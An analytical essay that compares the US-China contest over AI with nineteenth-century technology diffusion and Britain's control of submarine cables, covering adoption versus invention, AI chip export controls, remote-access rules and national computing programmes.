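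It is much harder to say which of Japan's advantages was decisive. The pseudonymous economics blogger pseudoerasmus (2014) points out in *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence* that the Ottoman Empire, Egypt, Iran and late Qing China all had reformers too, yet only Japan achieved sustained growth. With only one success, anything peculiar to Japan could explain it equally well, including its translated books, its land tax, its small size and its distance from Europe. The Ottomans also had Russia and Austria on their land borders and rebellions in the Balkans, and better engineers would not have removed either problem.

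A state could survive without modernising thoroughly. Ethiopia kept its independence until 1936 with imported rifles and a large army. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer between their colonies, though it lost a good deal of territory.

Building skills at home did not guarantee safety either. In the 1820s and 1830s Muhammad Ali, who governed Egypt under the Ottoman sultan, set up cotton mills, arsenals, a shipyard and technical schools with the help of French advisers. His army beat the sultan's twice. In 1840 Britain and Austria intervened on the sultan's side, drove the Egyptians out of Syria and made Muhammad Ali cut his army to 18,000 men. By contrast, no great power attacked Japan while it was building its schools and tax system, and from 1902 it had Britain as an ally.

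## Does the lesson that adoption matters more than invention hold for AI?

Japan, China and the Ottoman Empire all bought steamships and telegraph wire, but Japan got far more out of them. Several scholars expect a similar contest over AI, in which the United States and China will gain more from getting ordinary firms to use AI models well than from building the best model first.

### What the history is supposed to predict

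In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) compares AI with electricity and the digital computer. He concludes that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics, but very gradually, because many frictions slow their use.

In Stanford HAI's interview *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), Jeffrey Ding said AI might take four decades to affect national productivity. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, made its main advances in the 2010s, which would put the effect around the 2050s. He thought the U.S. and Chinese governments were paying too much attention to breakthroughs, and suggested "innovation vouchers" that small firms could spend on help from universities or leading companies. In The New Bazaar's podcast interview *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he also asked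 for more support for community colleges. In a more recent newspaper interview, which the blog climateerinvest reposted as *China vs. USA* (2026), he called the contest a "diffusion marathon".

Ding expects the United States to do better in that marathon. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), he told a Senate committee that China was far from being a scientific superpower, judged by its ability to spread technology. He later told The New Bazaar that China was close to the United States in highly cited papers and patents but well behind in using cloud computing and industrial software. He also counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published in a leading AI journal or conference. In 2020 and 2021 the United States had 159 and China had 29. That count is weak evidence for his case because such publishing is a sign of research strength,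 which his theory treats as secondary, and a university can do it without training many ordinary engineers. The figures are also five years old.

Ding and Dafoe extended the argument to war. They expect AI to strengthen armed forces less through autonomous weapons than through many improvements in communications, intelligence, logistics and planning, and through more productive factories. If AI follows electricity's timetable, the largest effects would come around the 2050s. They expect the biggest gains to go to armed forces that can draw on a wide pool of AI engineers, even if another country has the star researchers. They are cautious about the comparison with electricity, which rests on a single case. An electric motor could not act on its own as some AI systems can, and there is some evidence that newer general-purpose technologies have raised productivity sooner than older ones.

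The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why the delay should happen again. In a 2025 essay and a newsletter, both called AI as Normal Technology, they divide the path from invention to effect into four stages. Researchers improve a model, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and the last is the least predictable. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. On this view, a much better model does little to speed up the later stages, so even rapid progress in the laboratory would have slow effects outside it.

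### How far AI has spread

In his Stanford HAI interview, Ding cited a 2018 Census Bureau survey in which about 3 percent of American firms used AI. The survey predates today's chatbots, so it is useful only as a starting point.

Individuals took to chatbots quickly. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, reached 100 million users in about two months, though Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it apparently had only 200 million a year later. At a World Bank conference, Narayanan reported that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, which produces text and images, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. He and Kapoor summarise the difference as "deployment is not diffusion". Their best example is that almost a year after ChatGPT offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users tried one on a given day.

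Later events weaken the example. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI began choosing the model for users automatically, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that the use of thinking models rose dramatically. They take this as support for their view, since OpenAI had to improve a product to get people to use a capability. But a single update removed the obstacle, whereas factory owners needed decades to rearrange their machines around electric motors, and no motor supplier could quickly do it for them.

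*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives comparable figures for China. Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese. Because China has a much larger population, that would mean about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones. Productivity depends mainly on the share of people who use a technology, so the percentages matter more for Ding's argument. But total numbers also matter to the balance among the great powers, as they did for Germany in 1913. The estimate doesn't measure how much work people did with AI, which would be a better test.

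Evidence on productivity is thinner. In September 2025 Baily and colleagues still considered the future effect of generative AI uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that large gains may not come quickly, because earlier technologies have already sped up many of the tasks that AI can do, while regulation and other outside limits hold back the rest of the job. They add that competitors in law and scientific research may use the time they save to try to outdo one another. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023.

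Ding also assumes that no country can keep the best technology to itself, and the evidence strongly supports him. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different method, it put the average lag at about three months. Even a year is short compared with the three years Germany took to answer the *Dreadnought*, or the half-century that Britain led in submarine cables.

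### Compared with steam and the telegraph

According to CSIS, Microsoft claims that AI is spreading faster than any other general-purpose technology "in history". Whether that is true depends on how one measures the spread.

AI has plainly reached other countries faster than the telegraph or the steamship did. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found an average lag from invention to adoption of 56 years for the telegraph and 118 for steam and motor ships. By Microsoft's estimate, about one in seven working-age Chinese people was using AI three years after ChatGPT appeared. Comin and Hobijn's method needs decades of data, so it can't yet produce a figure for AI, but the gap is too large to be explained by the difference in method. AI spread faster because it ran on phones, computers and data networks that people already owned, while steamships and telegraph cables had to be built first.

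Measured by how much work it does, AI is behind where steam was in 1800, three decades after James Watt's patent. Steam then supplied roughly 23 percent of the combined power of Britain's steam engines and water wheels. AI's share of American work hours, by Narayanan's figures, was at most 3.5 percent. Even with its larger share, steam had added almost nothing to output per worker.

AI may raise productivity as much as steam did in less time. If AI raises output by a quarter during the hours when people use it, and they use it for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, it would raise output per worker across the economy by 0.1 to 0.9 percent. Steam added about 1 percent over the seventy years to 1830, so at the top of that range AI would have nearly matched it within three years of ChatGPT's release. The quarter is an assumption and may be too high, because saving time on one task helps little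 if another task holds up the work.

Some effects of a new technology arrive at once. The Atlantic telegraph cable changed the cotton trade within weeks because merchants already had offices, customers and credit on both sides of the ocean, and needed only the price. AI probably has similarly quick effects in translation and some kinds of programming, where the rest of the job can stay the same. The effects seem likely to be slower in hospitals and courts, where the law decides who is responsible for a mistake, as they were in factories that had to rearrange their machines.

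The forty-year delay also depends on the starting date. Ding starts in the 2010s, but someone who regards AI as the latest stage of computing could start in the 1950s or 1970s and conclude that most of the delay has passed. Steam's starting date is also debatable, since Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping mines more than fifty years before Watt's patent. Forty years is a reasonable guess from a few cases.

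### Can AI speed up its own development?

The main reason to doubt that adoption will matter more than invention for AI is that AI, unlike the steam engine, can already do part of the design work of improving the technology. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) describes AI as both a general-purpose technology and a new "method of invention", a way of making discoveries in many fields.

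Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how this might lead to an "intelligence explosion". AI systems could write better AI software, design better chips and help produce more of them, and each improvement would make the next one easier. They quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research group that studies such scenarios, who think that without an agreement to slow down "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely". They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

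Garfinkel writes in his chapter that if AI eventually replaced human labour in most fields, the closest comparisons would be the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming. Ding's advice would also lose some of its force, because he recommends training engineers to adapt AI to each firm's work, and a sufficiently capable AI could do much of that itself. He accepted part of this in the New Bazaar interview, where he said that using AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, might mostly require communicating clearly.

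Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible already, because coding agents have become crucial to AI engineering. But engineering is only part of research, and saving engineers' time does not show that each improvement makes the next one easier, as an explosion would require. Rendall and colleagues also point to critics of the whole idea, including the philosopher David Thorstad.

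Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that the field was nowhere close to AI that improves itself. The growing role of coding agents makes that less certain. Their deeper argument does not depend on that claim, because they think the limits that matter lie outside the AI system, in regulation, habits and the time that real-world testing takes. Ding similarly replies that people will still have to monitor the systems and organisations will still have to adapt. Both replies are stronger for the economy as a whole than for AI research, where the adopters are a few companies full of enthusiasts who work mostly on computers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. The blogger oliviahelens adds in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that gradual effects at the start don't show that AI will keep behaving like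 past technologies. That is true, since both sides predict a slow start.

### Could a short lead become decisive?

When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the one that starts ahead keeps the same proportional lead. At 3 percent a year, an economy that is one year ahead is 3 percent larger. Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025) that AI might change this by making growth accelerate, so that the leader could pull away without conquest.

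A simple model shows why. Suppose that an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, Y:

dY/dt = k × Y²

The solution is Y = 1 / (k × (T − t)), which grows without limit as the date t approaches T. No real economy could follow the formula that far, but it may describe a stretch of the way. If a rival follows the same path with a delay of d years, then with s years left before T the leader is (s + d)/s times as large:

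| Years left before T | Leader's size relative to a rival one year behind | Relative to a rival three months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 3.5 |

A lead that hardly matters at first becomes enormous near the end. But this result depends heavily on the delay and on the assumption that the rival never catches up by copying. Britain in the Industrial Revolution is the obvious precedent, and it never came close to outgrowing the rest of the world. Its share of world manufacturing peaked at about 23 percent, and foreigners were copying its cotton machinery within a generation.

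Secrets about AI may leak too. The philosopher Toby Ord studied the race for the atomic bomb and concluded that even with the security of Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, key ideas would escape and rival teams would stay close behind. Hatz (2025) reports his argument in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even a far superior AI could quickly overcome countermeasures, because brilliant ideas still have to pass through procurement and production. For example, a warship designed in an afternoon would still take years to build. But this objection has less force if AI also speeds up production, as people who expect an explosion predict.

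Governments may act on the fear of a decisive lead whether or not such a lead is possible. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang consider what would happen if a state tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. According to Hatz, they propose that rivals could deter the attempt by threatening to attack the data centres and other equipment it needed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It would let a state that had fallen behind cancel a lead it couldn't match.

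The weak point is poor information about rivals. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts can count missiles and aircraft but cannot easily count AI capabilities, and the tests for them are imprecise. A government might discover a rival's breakthrough too late, or bomb a data centre because of a false alarm. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched rivals were especially dangerous. In that model, spending on safety could raise the risk because it encouraged a state to use an immature system sooner.

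### Cyber attack as a weapon

Some uses of AI may resemble the Maxim gun more than the railway. Ding and Dafoe list cyberspace operations among the many military activities that AI will gradually improve. For an attacker, though, the change could be abrupt. A small team with a capable model can find and exploit software flaws without retraining an army or reorganising a factory.

Ding told The New Bazaar that the national security specialists who resist his theory imagine AI improving so fast that it becomes "an army of a hundred million programmers" able to carry out cyber attacks. He did not claim to have refuted them, and said the debate needed both his historical comparisons and their close knowledge of the laboratories. Rendall and colleagues describe a further danger, that one side might secretly break into the other's systems and the victim might then enter a confrontation without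 knowing how weak it had become.

Defence, by contrast, depends on diffusion. Once somebody finds a flaw, thousands of hospitals, utilities and small firms have to install the fix, and many are slow to do it. So a country with the best model might have an advantage for a time, even over one that used AI more widely in its economy. The advantage would probably fade as defenders used similar models to find the flaws first, as leads in weapons among the great powers usually did between 1815 and 1914. But a short war might end before the advantage faded, as the Austro-Prussian War did in 1866.

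### What would settle the argument

| What to watch | If adoption decides the contest | If a lead in invention can be decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress as AI does more of the research | Roughly steady | Clearly faster from year to year |
| Gap between the leading developer and its rivals | Stays at months, or shrinks | Widens |
| Where productivity rises most | In firms that retrain their staff and reorganise | Wherever the newest model is available |
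| Military effects | Many modest gains over decades | One capability that defeats a rival's defences within months |

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models are a year or less behind the best closed ones. This favours the adoption view, though the estimates compare types of model rather than countries. AI's effect on productivity is still too uncertain to favour either view. Both views could be right, since AI might take decades to raise national income and still give one state a dangerous military advantage for a year.

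### What Washington and Beijing assume

American policymakers have mostly treated AI as a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental tasks as well as the most competent people. Donald Trump's administration promised to remove regulatory barriers to winning, and Rendall and colleagues quote the president's summary, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also identifies slow adoption by large, established organisations as an obstacle and proposes ways to encourage faster adoption.

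Ding thinks both parties in Washington have tried, partly through export controls, to build a "Fortress America" around a technology no country can monopolise. He would prefer the United States to "run faster". In the New Bazaar interview he also warned, borrowing an argument from Michael Beckley, that a China whose growth was stalling might be more dangerous than a strong and stable one. Rendall and colleagues object to racing because the United States might lose, the race might start a war, or people might lose control of the AI. Ding objects because he doubts that AI could give one country a decisive lead, whereas their objection depends on taking that possibility seriously.

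Chinese policy sounds much closer to Ding's theory. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful tool and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Balavadze (2026), in *China's AI Strategy*, reports that the country's fifteenth Five-Year Plan treats AI as a general-purpose technology. In August 2025 the Chinese government set a target under its "AI Plus" programme for new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027. Culbreth (2026), in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, draws the usual contrast between the United States' pursuit of breakthroughs and China's pursuit of diffusion.

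The contrast is too simple. Chinese firms release some of the strongest open models in the world, and China could change its aims if it came to believe a lead might be decisive. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not "yet" appear intent on racing.

Setting a target for adoption also doesn't guarantee adoption. Ding told The New Bazaar that Soviet planners could meet their production targets without making small and medium-sized firms want the new technology, and that the Soviet Union launched the first satellite while the United States built the larger satellite economy. Officials in China can count devices sold more easily than they can tell whether a factory works better. Microsoft's figures suggest that a larger share of people used AI in the United States than in China in 2025, even though the United States had no comparable national target. Higher incomes and easier access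 to the leading models probably explain much of the gap.

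## Is control of chips and AI models like Britain's control of cables?

Ding's advice to spread AI widely assumes that a country can get the necessary chips and models. In 1900 France had a dense telegraph network at home but still needed British cables to reach Madagascar. In 2026 Chinese companies were eager to use AI, but American law stopped them from buying the best chips. The blogger aashishreddy calls Britain's cable network a close analogue for concentrated control of AI. He warns that other countries could become "model-taker" economies, dependent on foreign models and computing power that others can restrict.

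### When is a good strategic?

Governments call a great many goods strategic. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a stricter test, which they write as a formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is what the good contributes to the economy or the armed forces. An externality is a cost or benefit to the country that firms or military services ignore when they deal in the good. Nationalisation is how far that cost or benefit falls on one country and not on its rivals. The three factors are multiplied together, so a good that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns, for example, are essential to infantry, but most countries can easily build or buy them, so they are not strategic.

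Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality. Some industries, such as aircraft engines, are very hard to enter and favour firms that started early. Some technologies, such as railways, benefit many firms that did not pay for them. Some goods come from so few suppliers that a foreign government could cut them off. In the First World War, the British blockade kept Germany from importing Chilean nitrates for explosives. Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrate supply.

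Submarine cables fit the last case well. A French merchant had no reason to pay extra for a French line just because British officials could read the French foreign ministry's telegrams. According to Ding and Dafoe, chips show all three kinds of externality. They thought AI as a whole was strategic mainly because of its wide benefits, and that dependence on suppliers got disproportionate attention. They wrote before the United States restricted sales of AI chips to China in 2022, and dependence has become a more pressing concern since then.

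### Cables and chips compared

| | Submarine cables, about 1900 | AI chips and models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | About £2 million for the Pacific cable | Roughly $20 billion for a leading chip factory |
| Main suppliers | British firms, with well over half the world's cable length | Nvidia, which designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC, which makes them in Taiwan |
| Scarce complements | Cable ships, gutta-percha, landing rights | Chip-making machines, fast memory, data centres, electricity |
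| Power to watch | Operators handled every telegram | A company that runs a model for its customers can read their requests; a chip seller cannot |
| Power to delay or refuse | Censors in the cable stations | Export licences; withdrawal of an online service |
| Possible ways out | Rival cables, then radio | Chinese chips, open models, models that need less computing |

The United States controls much less of the supply chain than Britain did. British firms made the cable, laid it, repaired it and ran the stations. American firms design the leading AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and two of the three big suppliers of fast memory are South Korean. Washington's power over foreign manufacturers comes mostly from their use of American tools and software. TSMC's main factories are about a hundred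 miles from the Chinese coast, so in a war China could stop production there even if it couldn't take the factories over.

### What China could buy and make

After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in 2025, Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* describes the H200 as two generations behind Nvidia's best chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that took effect in January 2026. Nvidia could send China at most half as many H200s as it sold to American customers for domestic use. Each chip had to pass independent testing in the United States and was subject to a 25 percent tariff on its way to China.

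American officials then approved sales on a large scale. The head of the export control bureau pressed his staff to work faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records that a House committee released in November, covering Nvidia and AMD chips that officials approved between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped".

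By then Beijing was the main obstacle to sales. About 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong because China would not allow large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several big internet companies got about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter to 25 October, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. The equivalent in 1900 would have been Britain offering France the use of its cables and France turning down most of the offer to protect its own cable-makers.

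China's own output is harder to measure. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper Global Times, cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 34 percent of the market, and Huawei shipped 572,000. That implies a market of about two million chips in six months. Li's July report, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026), called H200 deliveries negligible, so most of Nvidia's 678,000 chips were probably other models. Counting chips also ignores how much more powerful some are than others.

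Huawei's Eric Xu claims that Ascend chips have already outsold Nvidia's in China, according to the Russian ServerNews report *Глава Huawei*. That conflicts with IDC's figures, unless he was counting different chips or a later period. He also admitted that the Ascend chips are less powerful and that Huawei can't make enough of them even for Chinese customers.

The United States probably has a larger lead in installed computing power than in sales of new chips. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified was in the United States, and about 15 percent was in China. These shares are rough, because the list covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world total and companies and governments have built much more since.

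### Owning chips and renting them

A chip keeps working after its seller and the seller's government have turned hostile, whereas Britain's cable customers lost service at once when it cut a cable or closed a station. Ding and Dafoe similarly distinguish goods that a country must keep buying from technologies, such as nuclear weapons, that it doesn't need to keep buying. Their classic case of the first kind is oil. Japan got 80 percent of its oil from the United States before the American embargo of 1941, and it could not store enough to do without imports.

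Chips fall somewhere between oil and nuclear weapons, because they last for years but developers want more every year. If two countries start with equal stocks, and one doubles its stock each year while the other can buy nothing, the first will have four times as much computing power after two years. So refusing to sell chips works slowly, more like stopping a rival's shipbuilding than cutting its telegraph lines.

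Renting time on chips is much closer to the cable case. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips. Chinese companies could not buy the chips but apparently could rent them through data centres in those countries. The owners of the machines could end the service at any moment.

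On 19 November 2026 the United States began to control this trade. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing limits on chip sales. A licence is now required if a data centre anywhere will give more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A chip's score is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 of these chips, less than a tenth of what several Chinese firms had each bought directly.

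The new rule also applies to chips already installed abroad, if their owners start using them to serve such customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that operators already over the limit had 90 days to get a licence, and that the rule covers renting computing power to train models for Chinese companies. Chip exports to Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries now need licences too, with an exception for American companies operating there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In effect, the exception favours American data centres abroad, much as landing rights favoured British cable companies.

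Chinese renting of Nvidia chips was probably a large business. *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rules might cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in revenue next year. Direct sales to China at the October quarter's rate would bring in less than $10 billion a year. But the forecast covers more than Chinese renting, and Nvidia expects other customers to buy whatever it can't sell in China.

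American officials will find the rule harder to enforce than British censors found theirs, because the censors worked inside the cable stations. Washington has to rely on foreign operators to find out who owns their customers, and can punish them mainly by refusing them more chips. The rule may also fail in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise companies that selling computing capacity was outside its rules. The bureau had also backed a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had them.

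### Copying a model

Unlike a submarine cable, an AI model can be copied, because its weights, the numbers it learns in training, are data. Anyone who obtains them can run the model on their own machines without the developer seeing what they do with it. The weights of open models, which trail the best closed ones by a year or less, are published for others to use legally. If the publisher stopped releasing weights, a country that relied on them might lose access to the next version, but it would keep the one it had. It would still need chips to run the model for millions of people.

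Closed models are much more like the cables. The company that runs the model handles every request, so it can read what customers send and refuse to serve them. In July 2024 OpenAI blocked access to its models from China, and Chinese companies offered developers discounts to switch to their own models. Because substitutes were available, the loss does not seem to have done China much lasting harm.

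Chinese officials also worry that Nvidia's chips might let Americans spy on them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20, an earlier chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that there were any, and nobody has published evidence of one, so Chinese officials have weaker grounds for suspicion than the French officials who sent telegrams through British stations. Ding and Dafoe had already described the risk of a rival tampering with a component before the buyer gets it, which they called a "poisoned-chalice logic".

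### Controls in peacetime

Britain cut Germany's cables only once they were at war. The United States began restricting chips in peacetime, which gives China years to adapt and gives both governments something to bargain over. In November 2026, days after Washington announced its new rule, Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the suspension would soon expire. Chipmakers use gallium and germanium in some kinds of chip.

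So each side controls something the other needs. Britain was in a similar position in 1914, because it relied on Germany for most of its synthetic dyes. But by the time Britain cut Germany's cables in the Channel, the two governments had nothing left to bargain over.

### What would play the part of wireless?

Radio freed other countries from British cables because it did the same job without any cable. Huawei's chips are more like the German cables of the 1900s, a domestic version of the leader's technology rather than a different technology that replaces it.

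Synthetic nitrogen is a closer precedent. German chemists had learned to make nitrogen compounds from air shortly before the First World War, and Ding and Dafoe cite the view that Germany might have lost much earlier without this process. The equivalent in AI would be a way to build strong models with very little computing power, or with chips that any country could make.

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of the slower chips that Nvidia designed for China, and put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies with far more chips could use them too. A more efficient method helps a country with few chips catch up only if extra computing power eventually stops making models much better, and nobody has shown that it does.

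Radio took more than thirty years to get from Hertz's experiments to cheap shortwave sets, so a substitute for American chips may be slow to arrive too. Publishers of open models cannot control who uses them, just as radio operators could not choose who listened.

### National computing programmes and the threat of attack

Many governments have begun to build their own computing capacity. In 2024 India approved a programme worth about $1.25 billion, part of which subsidises computing time for companies and researchers. In February 2025 the European Union announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That October, Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies.

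Such programmes protect a country if a foreign company withdraws its service, but they give much less protection against the American government, because most of the chips come from Nvidia, an American company. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) compare this with buying foreign warplanes, since a state that can't design and build its own always depends on a partner. They suggest measuring independence by the share of a country's computing power and leading models that comes from its own sources. This is a sensible measure, but a data centre full of American chips should count as only partly independent.

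The aashishreddy post recommends using several suppliers, keeping some spare capacity at home or with allies, and making sure work can move between suppliers. That is good advice for models and cloud services but less useful for chips, since Nvidia and AMD are both American and depend on TSMC. Relying on a single domestic supplier is risky too. In 1988 Avtex, the only maker of a rayon fibre needed for American missiles and rockets, announced that it was closing. American officials had overlooked the risk and had to negotiate a deal to keep the company open.

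A country's data centres are also targets. Clancy and Naugle mention that Iran has targeted data centres with drones, and that an enemy could also attack the electricity and water supplies they need. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects, so it can't show how much damage such attacks would do. A data centre is much easier to find than a cable on the sea floor, and far harder to replace. In 1914 repair crews could splice a cable within weeks, but a large data centre can take a year or more to build and may need chips that its owner can no longer buy. An attack does more damage if a national programme is concentrated at a few large sites.

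### Do the controls slow China down?

Critics of export controls argue that they push China to build its own chip industry. In June 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two firms were set to dominate the country's market for AI servers. Global Times reports that third-quarter revenue at the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads was almost nineteen times higher than a year earlier. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the story, and new companies can grow that fast from a small base. Xu explained the motive, according to ServerNews, by saying that people in China would not accept outsiders deciding what they could buy. French and German officials reached much the same conclusion about British cables during the Boer War.

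Ding and Dafoe describe a risk to the United States as well. American firms had about half of the world market for chip-making equipment, an industry in which large sales pay for the next generation of machines. If Washington stops them from selling to China, European and Japanese competitors may take the business and use the profits to overtake them.

Supporters of the controls can point to what China still can't make. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce this memory in volume, and the United States bars the three main foreign suppliers from selling it to China. Huawei says it has its own design but won't say who makes it. CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, also lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that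 print the finest circuits. These limits, along with Huawei's admission that it can't meet domestic demand, are good evidence that the controls still reduce the computing power available to China.

The growth of Chinese chipmakers is weaker evidence that the controls backfired, because the chipmakers might have grown anyway. The Chinese government published its "Made in China 2025" plan for self-reliance in 2015, seven years before the main restrictions, and demand for AI chips has soared everywhere. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong are better evidence, because Chinese officials kept out chips that Chinese companies wanted. ServerNews traces that policy to 2025, when Washington banned the weaker H20 and Beijing began steering firms towards Chinese chips. Relaxing the controls now would probably not make China as dependent on Nvidia as it was before.

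A restriction that leaves China short of computing power in 2026 might also leave it with a stronger chip industry in 2036. Germany's own cables did not protect it in 1914 because they ran through waters that the Royal Navy controlled. China would be safer from that kind of loss if it learned to make everything it needs, since its factories would be on its own territory.
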